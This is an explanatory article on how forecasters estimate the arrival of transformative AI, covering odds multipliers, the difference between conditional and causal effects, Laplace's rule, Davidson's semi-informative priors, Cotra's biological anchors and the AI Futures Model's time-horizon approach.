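# How much unknown factors could shift the odds of transformative AI, and how far guessed causal weights can be trusted

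## What does it mean to say that a factor shifts the odds of transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) set out the idea for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted a name for the kind of AI that would matter most to its giving. Since then, researchers, forecasting platforms and AI companies have published many estimates of when transformative AI, or a related milestone, will arrive.

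Those estimates depend on factors, meaning anything that could make the arrival more or less likely, or bring it sooner or later. Some factors have a track record. Computing, for example, has grown cheaper for decades, and a forecaster can look up what followed. A factor is unprecedented if there are no past cases from which anyone could measure its effect. Nobody can look up how fast AI progresses once AI systems do most of the research, or how much time the world gains when leading developers halt their own training runs. A factor's causal weight is the size and direction of its effect on the event, and for an unprecedented factor this weight is a guess.

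### The event and the date

Karnofsky thought that the comparison with the industrial revolution left much to judgement, so he added a second definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways. An AI system would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives a transition on that scale. It would also qualify if it could perform, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of the world's wages in 2016. AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, would qualify if it became the main driver of such a transition. He called even this definition "far from precise" and noted that neither definition strictly implies the other.

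Three years later, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) still found it far from obvious what change on the scale of the industrial revolution would amount to. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up what AI can do with what it has done to the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when people deploy it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. So a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030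 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives separate probabilities for two of these events in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He puts a 50% chance on AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and a 50% chance on AI actually doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. How much a factor shifts the odds depends on which event is being forecast. For example, a law that slowed companies' adoption of AI would barely change the first probability but could change the second a lot.

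The wording of a survey question can also move a forecast, by more than one might expect. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events look nearly the same, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap. It appeared again in the December 2024 round, for which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, gives 2042 and 2098. The form of the question also affected the answers. In the 2023 round, researchers who were given a probability and asked for the year put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those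 given a year and asked for the probability put it 34 years away. Many proposed factors would need a large effect to move a forecast by that much.

The concept is useful even without a sharp boundary. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares it to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say at which step they entered the cloud, but it makes sense to plan for it from the valley. Ord sets his own threshold at AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives a median of 2038 for reaching it, an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away, and about a 1 in 5 chance within five years. A forecast therefore needs a date, because the same beliefs give a probability of about 20% within five years and 50% by 2038.

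### Probability, odds and the odds multiplier

Suppose the probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 is 30%. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so the odds here are 0.30/0.70, or 3 to 7. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two converts the odds back to a probability: 3/(3 + 7) = 30%. Betting markets rely on the same conversion. In an example from Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), people settle on staking $4 against $1 that carbon emissions will rise, which implies a probability of 4/5, or 80%.

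An odds multiplier is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. It raises the odds if it is above 1 and lowers them if it is below 1. If a factor doubles the odds in the invented forecast, 3 to 7 becomes 6 to 7, and the probability rises to 6/13, about 46%. If it halves them, 3 to 7 becomes 1.5 to 7, and the probability falls to about 18%.

A factor's effect is expressed as a multiplier on the odds rather than the probability because doubling a probability of 60% would give 120%, while doubling the odds always gives a valid probability. The same multiplier moves different forecasts by different amounts. Doubling the odds raises a forecast of 1% to about 2%, one of 50% to 67%, and one of 95% only to 97%.

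To combine several factors, forecasters often use log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, because they can then add instead of multiplying. With natural logarithms, doubling the odds adds about 0.69 to the log-odds and halving them subtracts the same amount, whatever the starting forecast.

| Odds multiplier | Odds | Log-odds | Probability (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.3 to 7 | −3.15 | 4% |
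| 1/2 | 1.5 to 7 | −1.54 | 18% |
| 1 (no effect) | 3 to 7 | −0.85 | 30% |
| 2 | 6 to 7 | −0.15 | 46% |
| 10 | 30 to 7 | +1.46 | 81% |

On this scale, a factor that doubles the odds and another that halves them cancel exactly only if each has the same effect whether or not the other is present. This condition may not hold: a halt in training runs, for instance, would probably also reduce how much AI systems could contribute to AI research, so a forecaster could not simply add the two effects.

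### When the factor may never occur

So far the factor was certain to operate. Usually it is not: developers may halt their training runs, or they may carry on. The law of total probability handles this by weighting each case by its chance. If q is the probability that the factor occurs, then

P(event) = q × P(event if the factor occurs) + (1 − q) × P(event if it does not).

Suppose that q is 20% and that the invented 30% is the forecast *without* the factor. If the factor would double the odds, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 30%, or about 33%, so a sixteen-point change when the factor is present raises the overall forecast by about three points. If the factor would halve the odds, the overall forecast is 0.2 × 18% + 0.8 × 30%, or about 28%. Even a factor that multiplied the odds by ten would raise the forecast only to about 40%. Because no probability can exceed 100%, q alone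 limits how far the factor can move the forecast, and worst-case bounds start from this limit.

The forecaster who said 30% may have already allowed for a 20% chance of the factor. In that case 30% is the overall forecast on the left-hand side of the equation, and adding the factor again would count it twice. If the factor doubles the odds, the forecast would then be about 27% without the factor and about 42% with it. Published forecasts do not always make clear which kind of number they are. The survey by Grace and colleagues is unusually explicit about disruptions to science. For the question about all tasks, it told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date is a forecast for the undisturbed case. An overall forecast would also require the chance of a disruption and the forecast that would follow one.

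### Three kinds of ignorance

A forecaster who knew q and the odds multiplier could stop here, but in practice three quite different things can be unknown.

One unknown is the strength of a factor that everybody has on the list. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, is the obvious example. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls it one of the biggest blank spots in his model. It could fizzle out for lack of computing power, or progress could "go vertical". In a forecasting model, this is uncertainty about the value of a parameter, a number that the model needs as input. Not knowing a factor's strength is a reason to move a 30% forecast towards 50%, because the possible increase and decrease in probability don't cancel out. If a factor is equally likely to double or halve the odds in the invented 30% forecast, the probability becomes either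 46% or 18%, which average 32%. If it is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by ten, the average is 43%.

A forecaster can also have the wrong model. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, one of the most influential in the field, estimates when enough computing power will be available to match some benchmark, typically an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Such estimates differ by orders of magnitude, which is again uncertainty about a parameter. But Sarma and colleagues also point out that the step from brain-equivalent computing to general intelligence is an undemonstrated assumption. If that assumption is wrong, the forecast suffers from model error, a fault in the model's structure that no estimate of the brain's computing power can correct.

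Unlisted factors are those the forecaster has not thought of, so they appear nowhere in the model. Nobody can name a current one without listing it, but past ones are easy to find. Ord notes in the Forethought essay that nine years before he wrote it, there were no large language models and no transformers, the design on which those models run. A forecaster in 2016 could have made a careful list of what might speed up AI and would still have missed the developments that actually sped it up. Alexander keeps some probability for dates after 2045 partly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", which allows for factors he cannot enter separately.

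Better measurements of how much AI helps AI researchers would reduce the uncertainty about self-improvement. But they would not correct a wrong equation, and researchers cannot measure a factor they haven't thought of. Deciding how much uncertainty to allow for these two problems is harder than setting a parameter.

### "Likelier with" and "likelier because of"

Suppose forecasters agree that transformative AI by 2035 is more likely in futures where companies invest heavily in AI than in futures where they don't. It doesn't follow that heavy investment makes early arrival more likely, as a small invented example shows.

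Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the key technical problems are nearly solved. If they are, the probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2035 is 60%; if not, it is 20%. The overall probability is again the invented 30%. Suppose also that investors can partly tell whether the problems are nearly solved, so they invest heavily in 80% of the futures where they are and in 20% of the others, but that the money has no effect. The probability of arrival is then 43% given heavy investment and 23% without it. Investment appears to multiply the odds by 2.5, but its real odds multiplier is 1, so the probability would still be 30% if a government forced companies to invest.

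The 43% is a conditional probability, which is what an observer should expect after *learning* that investment is heavy. A causal weight measures what would change if someone *made* investment heavy and left everything else alone. The essay *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* makes the same distinction between observing a condition and bringing it about. Conditional probabilities are the right inputs to the law of total probability for someone who only wants to know what will happen, but they can badly mislead someone deciding what to do. Sarma and colleagues make a related complaint about forecasts in general, that a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether any particular action would change it.

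Actual investment is more complicated than the example, because it buys chips and pays researchers, and so surely has some effect. But Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that spend the most are often the ones that predict the earliest arrival, so that spending and prediction reinforce each other, and that some firms may spend only for fear of falling behind a rival. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, who predicted the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, later called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every manufacturer knew that it had to keep up. Early arrival is therefore more probable when investment is heavy partly because of what the money buys and partly because of what investors already knew, in unknown proportions.

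Dynomight describes two ways in which such a mixture arises. Causation may run backwards: if rising emissions frighten voters into demanding a climate treaty, the treaty will be correlated with higher emissions even if it has no effect on them. Or a hidden common cause may drive both. In 2022, betting markets put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and other market prices implied about 5% if it did not. The zone could have led to escalation, or declaring it could merely have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to do other dangerous things.

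With AI, the same problem could even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. If developers halt training runs mainly when their systems have become alarmingly capable, a halt is evidence that transformative AI is close. Forecasters could correctly say that transformative AI is more likely to arrive by 2035 given a halt, even though every halt delays it.

Checking which came first doesn't solve this. Money invested in 2027 cannot be the result of an arrival in 2033, but both may follow from laboratory results that investors saw in 2026. Randomisation solves it because, if a coin toss decides whether the factor occurs, neither a hidden cause nor the outcome itself can influence the choice, and the two conditional probabilities differ only by the causal effect. *When are time series predictions causal?* (2026) gives a formal counterpart, a theorem stating assumptions under which the difference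 between two such predictions equals the average causal effect. One version allows the predictions to take background variables into account, but outside forecasters lack the background they need here, which is what investors and developers know privately. Nor will anyone randomise whether the leading AI companies stop training.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) considers forecasts that influence both the condition and the outcome, as a widely read forecast about AI investment might. It separates the cases that people can later observe from the ones that they cannot. If investment stays heavy until 2035, people will learn whether transformative AI arrived, but not what would have happened without the money. The causal weight is the difference between the two, so waiting for the outcome is not enough to measure it.

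## How do forecasters put a number on something that has never happened?

Transformative AI has never arrived, but forecasters can count the years that have passed without it. The simplest way to turn that count into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrated the rule by asking how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Davidson thought the resulting probability was far too high, and he built a more careful method by correcting the rule's faults.

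### Laplace's rule of succession

Forecasters can treat each year as a trial that either produces AGI or fails, and assume that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p. Laplace treated every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Now picture each trial as the drawing of a random number between 0 and 1, with success if the number falls below p. Since p is itself equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, n failures in a row mean that p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers. Each of those numbers has the same chance of being the smallest, so the probability of n failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the probability of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials all fail once n have failed, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is the rest:

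P(success within m trials after n failures) = m/(n + m + 1).

Most accounts date AI research from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. Counting each year from then until 2026 as a failure gives n = 70, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But someone could argue that serious attempts began only in 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning. That leaves 14 failures, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40%. The two calculations differ only in their starting date. A forecaster could get the invented 30% by counting from 2004.

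The starting date has this much influence because the rule gives implausibly high odds before any failures are recorded. It starts with a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. Only failures lower these odds, and the starting date determines how many are counted. The length of a trial also affects the result, though there is no good reason it should. Davidson found that the 91% becomes 83% if a trial lasts two years and 99% if it lasts a month.

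### Semi-informative priors

A prior is the probability someone assigns before looking at particular evidence. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI had not arrived. This person knows nothing about what AI systems can do, but has common sense and some knowledge of how long other technologies took. Davidson called this person's forecast a "semi-informative" prior.

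The main repair is to replace Laplace's 50% with a first-trial probability that the forecaster chooses. If it is 1/N, and everything else stays as in Laplace's rule, the formula becomes

P(success within m trials after n failures) = m/(n + m + N − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. People can debate the choice of N because a first-trial probability of 1/N implies an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials. Choosing 1/300 per year in 1956 implies an even chance of AGI within about three centuries. The table applies the formula to the ten years from 2026.

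| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 40% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the starting date hardly matters, because a few decades of failure wouldn't surprise someone who expected success to take centuries. Forecasters must instead use their judgement to choose the first-trial probability, and lowering it from 1/100 to 1/1000 cuts the resulting estimate to about a sixth.

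Another setting controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. Davidson called it the number of virtual successes, as if the forecaster had already seen some trials before the real ones started. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years of research then fail. With one virtual success, the chance for the next year falls to 1/150. With 0.1 virtual successes it falls to 1/600, and with ten it falls only to 1/105. Davidson chose values between 0.5 and 1 by judging which of these changes looked reasonable. Within that range, the setting makes little difference when trials are calendar years.

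A year in which thousands of people work on AI surely offers more chances of success than a year in which a few dozen do, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far, instead of a calendar year. He assumed AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, and faster growth means more trials each year. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead counted 1% increases in the largest amount of compute (computing power) used to develop a single AI system, the estimate rose to 15%.

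Counting compute takes more guesses than counting years. The forecaster has to predict spending, and Davidson tried both $100 million and $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036. One version of the calculation also needs a guessed causal weight, the number of doublings of compute that raise the chance of AGI as much as one doubling of research effort. Davidson used about five, based on progress in image recognition. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and the lower spending figure, a weight of five gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036, while a weight of one gives 13% and a weight of ten gives 4.4%.

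### Choosing reference classes

Davidson set the first-trial probability using four reference classes, which are groups of cases that resemble the one in question. He considered the argument from each fairly weak.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 if conservative, 1/50 if optimistic | most informative |
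| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

For the first class he listed 11 scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years. He tried to adjust for the failed fields that such a list leaves out. The third class is a check against absurd results. If scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and the method gives each a high chance, it will predict more revolutions per decade than anyone should expect.

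The four classes give different figures: the optimistic figure from the first, 1/50, is six times the strict ceiling from the third. The mathematical conjectures had the best data, but Davidson couldn't rely on them alone because he doubted that solving a conjecture is much like developing AGI. He found no formula useful for combining the four classes. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central value, and said others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

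For his final estimate, he gave 30% weight each to counting years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He says he set these weights by intuition. He then adjusted them by Bayes' rule, so that a version of the model lost weight if it had given AGI a high chance of arriving before 2020. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weights, their weights after 64 years of failure are about 7%, 36% and 56%.

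The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. He also thought the state of AI in 2020 might rule out AGI by 2025. Assuming AGI had not arrived by then lowered the central estimate to 4.6%.

These are starting points, since the method deliberately ignores everything known about actual AI systems. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI by 2036 and transformative AI by the end of 2035 are the same event. To get from Davidson's 8% to the invented 30%, a forecaster would need further evidence with a combined odds multiplier of about 5. The multiplier would need to be about 2 starting from 18%, and about 42 starting from 1%. So two people who interpret the evidence about current systems in exactly the same way could still reach very different probabilities.

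### Biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model starts from the question of how much compute AGI needs, which Davidson's main method avoids. Cotra estimated how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI system, then looked for the year in which a developer could afford that many.

Cotra based her estimates of the computing requirement, which she called anchors, on biology. A low anchor is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. By the figures in the Open Philanthropy report on priors, this is about 10^15 operations a second for thirty years, or 10^24 in all, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. A very high anchor is all the computation in the nervous systems of animals over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10^41. The estimates in between are for training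 a system with roughly the computing power of a brain. They differ mainly in whether the system must learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead, since longer tasks take more compute to learn.

The highest and lowest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and no experiment in 2020 could have shown which anchor was right. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and combined them, which gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI.

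Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, although critics attacked it and the weights look like the weakest part of the method. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, which leaves the average close to the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized system that plans over hours to days. Using only that anchor barely changes the forecast. He can't tell whether the method worked as intended or Cotra was lucky.

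Cotra's error was in how fast she expected the affordable amount of compute to grow. Part of that growth comes from algorithmic progress, as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She thought progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built, so she lowered the rate. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other, and that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment.

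Cotra's assumption implied that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, which means a given amount of compute goes three times as far each year. Her estimate drew on progress in matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task, and algorithms improve much faster on tasks at the frontier. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she left out the length of training runs. Astral Codex Ten reports that, overall, effective compute (compute multiplied by how efficiently developers can use it) grew about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she had expected.

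Alexander describes a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold a year in about 12. A wrong growth rate can therefore shift a forecast by a decade even if every anchor is right.

In 2022 Cotra brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040. She also raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from about 15% to 35%, which triples the odds. Some of this came from correcting her estimate of how much compute a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of almost ten. Part of the shift also came from forecasting a less demanding event, because she now thought that AI able to automate most machine-learning research would transform the world almost as quickly as AI able to automate science in general.

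Her 2020 model also left out any outside event that might halt normal progress in AI research. The 2050 median, like the survey dates of Grace and colleagues, therefore assumes that no such event occurs. Newer models, such as the one from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimate the compute requirement from the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can already complete.

### Analogies for a single factor

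The methods described so far give a probability for the whole event. The causal weight of a single unprecedented factor is harder to estimate. Forecasters can ask experts for it, but otherwise they usually have to find something similar that has already happened.

Companies need time to put a new technology to use, and the slow electrification of American factories suggests a long delay between capable AI and its effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues use this analogy but warn against relying on it. Factories had to install electrical equipment, whereas software can reach users through the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help companies adopt it, which electric motors could not do. This last difference is the most problematic because it is part of what makes AI unprecedented, and the analogy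 contains no information about it.

Cotra's use of image classifiers was the same kind of analogy. The data were good and came from AI research itself, but image classifiers differed from the technology being forecast in how much room they had left to improve. A forecaster can easily overlook such a difference because the data don't show it.

At least two classes fit the regulation of AI. Governments let cars, aeroplanes and computers spread with fairly few rules at first, but they tightly control nuclear power and human cloning. All of these technologies had the potential to change society, and AI resembles both groups. Suppose the first pattern of regulation would leave the invented 30% unchanged, and the second would halve the odds, which lowers the probability to 18%. A forecaster who finds the two patterns equally likely should average the two probabilities, which gives 24%. One who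 gives the first pattern three times the weight of the second gets 27%.

Averaging like this, which statisticians call taking a mixture, is right when one of the classes is the correct guide and nobody knows which. But a discussion of Cotra's anchors under *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* points out that if transformative AI has to meet every one of several requirements, the forecaster should use the latest of their dates. If meeting any one of them is enough, the forecaster should use the earliest. So a forecaster has to decide how the classes are related before choosing weights, and that decision may change the forecast more than the weights do.

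The same discussion mentions a third rule, which weights each estimate by its precision (the inverse of the squared uncertainty). Statisticians use it to combine independent measurements of a single quantity, but it can give badly wrong results when analogies disagree. Suppose one analogy suggests that adoption of AI will take 2 years, give or take 1, and another suggests 30 years, give or take 10. Weighting by precision gives about 2.3 years, give or take 1. The slow analogy barely affects the result because its estimate was vaguer. A mixture with equal weights keeps a 50% chance of a delay of around 30 years, which is much closer to what the forecaster believes.

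### Do such priors only restate the forecaster's choices?

One objection is that the forecaster's choice of inputs determines the forecast. Davidson's inputs allow anything from 1% to 18%, and he chose them partly by checking whether the resulting forecasts looked sensible. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of his framework, argues that the framework is useless because nobody can say what a "first trial" of AGI would be, let alone give it a sensible probability.

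The objection is largely correct about where the numbers come from, but forecasters make such choices anyway, and a formula makes them state which ones. If one person says 2% and another says 10%, they can check whether they disagree about how hard AGI looked in 1956, when serious attempts began, or whether compute matters more than time. However, only some of the choices are easy to see. *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) opens by remarking that readers of a less than ideal mathematical paper have to dig for key assumptions scattered through it. Davidson's 8%, for instance, depends on an exchange rate between research and compute that enters the calculation several steps earlier.

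The formula can also rule out some extreme positions, or at least some reasons for holding them. In Davidson's framework, decades of failed attempts to build AGI can lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to somewhere below 5%, but hardly to 1%. People often cite those failures as a reason to think AGI must be far off, but anyone who puts the chance at 1% must also have a very low first-trial probability. That means believing that AGI already looked likely to take many centuries in 1956, before any attempt had failed. Some people may believe that, but they need to defend it separately from the argument about decades of failure.

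Very high first-trial probabilities are also hard to defend. A value of 1/10 implies that AGI had an even chance of arriving by 1965. If the forecaster also began with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible, the failures up to 2020 would raise that chance to 67%. AI optimists would rarely accept this conclusion, so they have a reason to choose a lower value.

The reliability of these limits depends on the framework's assumption that each trial has the same chance of success, which is plainly false for a technology that develops in stages. Davidson therefore compared the framework with a model in which researchers must complete ten steps in order. After about fifty years, the two models agreed to within a factor of two on the chance of success in the next year. But he set the chance of success in the first century to be equal in both models and assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained.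 Most forecasters now rely on evidence about those remaining steps. He also proposed testing the method directly by collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and seeing how it would have done on them. He left that test for future work, so his report gives no evidence about whether events that the method rates at 8% happen about 8% of the time.

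## How much of a current forecasting model is measured, and how much is guessed?

Davidson and Cotra built their models before anyone had measured the length of tasks AI systems could complete on their own. The AI Futures Project built its AI Futures Model around such measurements. It released the model in December 2025 and updated its forecasts in April and August 2026. The model simulates AI systems gradually taking over AI research, so it needs numbers for recursive self-improvement, which has never operated at full strength. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) say in *AI Futures Model* that only some of the model's parameter values are based on data and that the others are "intuitive guesses".

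The model's main output is a date for the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. This is a narrower event than transformative AI and would probably come earlier. The date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made this condition explicit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because some of them had been assuming no slowdown, while their documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for one.

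### How the model works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a task takes people when the system succeeds at it at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. In 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The model's first stage runs from today to the automated coder. The forecaster guesses what time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model converts this guess into an amount of effective compute. It then simulates when a leading developer will have that much. Shortages of chips, money or researchers can delay the date, while AI help with coding can bring it forward.

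The second stage ends with an AI that matches the best human researchers in research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. By this point AI systems write all the code, but developers still need compute to run experiments, so faster coding helps less and less. In the third stage AI systems do all the research, and the model projects their progress up to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means an AI whose lead over the best humans, in virtually every cognitive task, is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

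The same equation governs software efficiency, S, in all three stages:

growth rate of S = R / S^β.

R is research effort, which combines research taste with the rate at which a developer can run experiments. β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software efficiency, S, has quadrupled, researchers need twice their original effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. AI systems raise R as they improve, so progress accelerates if R grows faster than S^β and slows down if R grows more slowly.

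With Lifland's median settings from December 2025, each doubling of software efficiency improves research taste by about 0.25 doublings, but keeping up the pace takes about 0.32 doublings of extra effort. If only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would therefore take about 20% longer than the last. Taste would have to improve only about a quarter faster for each doubling to be quicker than the last, as happens in 38% of the simulations. So whether self-improvement through better taste would accelerate or fade depends on the inputs.

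### Which inputs have data behind them?

Each simulation draws the uncertain parameters from ranges the forecaster chose. The spread of dates reflects how unsure the forecaster is about the inputs. The table sorts the main inputs by the evidence for them.

| Input | What it rests on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of released AI systems | METR's timed tasks | measured |
| Revenue of leading AI companies so far | company figures | measured |
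| Current doubling time of the horizon | METR's results, and a judgement about which years to count | partly measured |
| Current speed-up of coding from AI | studies, staff surveys and private estimates | partly measured |
| Future growth of compute and research staff | past growth, and a judgement about when it will slow | partly measured |
| How fast AI research taste improves | how quickly AI systems passed through the human range on other measures | partly measured |
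| Horizon that an automated coder needs | judgement; Kokotajlo asks whether a month is enough or 100 years are necessary | guessed |
| Whether horizon doublings get shorter | arguments, and a few data points that fit several curves | guessed |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour | judgement; the 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times the normal speed | guessed |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model. Thomas Kwa, who wrote that note and built a simpler model with 8, also points to guesses in the equations. For example, the share of coding that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. The ceiling has to be above 100% because a curve that levelled off at exactly 100% would never reach full automation, but Kwa calls the choice of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

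An input can be based on data and still be uncertain. To estimate how much AI currently speeds up coding at AI companies, Kokotajlo started from a METR study that found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, staff at the AI company Anthropic gave estimates averaging 4 times, though they may well have overestimated. Kokotajlo chose 2, but a forecaster could defend a noticeably different number from the same evidence.

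*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) shows how a forecast can combine data and judgement. New METR results helped persuade Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

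To compare the two changes, suppose an AI system starts with a one-hour horizon and every doubling takes equally long. With a doubling time of 5.5 months, it would reach three working years (6,000 hours) in 69 months. A doubling time of 4 months reduces this to 50 months, and also lowering the requirement to one working year reduces it to 44. Most of the reduction in this example comes from the doubling time, which is the input with data behind it.

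Even so, the 4-month figure is a forecast as well as a measurement, because it matters only if the recent pace continues. In December, Kokotajlo had thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. He suspected that progress had sped up because developers were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and reward. They could not keep expanding it at that rate once it took up most of their training compute.

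After the April update, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. They had built the model together and used the same METR data, so the two-year difference came from their judgements.

### Does each doubling take less time than the last?

Changing one guessed parameter can shift the forecast date more than any disagreement between the authors does. The parameter first became controversial in an earlier model, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027.

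In the simpler version of that model, the 80% time horizon started at 15 minutes and its first doubling took 4.5 months. The target was a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years (20,000 hours, at 2,000 working hours a year), while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic guessed a month and a half (250 hours).

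Reaching 20,000 hours from 15 minutes takes about 16.3 doublings. If every doubling takes 4.5 months, that is 73 months. But suppose each doubling is shorter than the one before by a fraction a. The first takes T months, the next T(1 − a), the next T(1 − a)^2, and so on. Adding up n doublings gives a total of

T(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a months.

When a is negative, the same formula works for doublings that get longer. The table leaves out any extra speed-up from AI doing research, which the AI 2027 model added separately.

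| Each doubling is | Months to 16 hours | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 35 | 71 | 168 | never |
| the same length | 27 | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% shorter | 24 | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% shorter | 21 | 29 | 37 | 45 |

The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling takes either as long as the one before or 10% less time, with a small chance of slower growth. For Lifland's target, assuming the shrinking doubling times instead of equal ones is enough to cut the wait from about six years to three.

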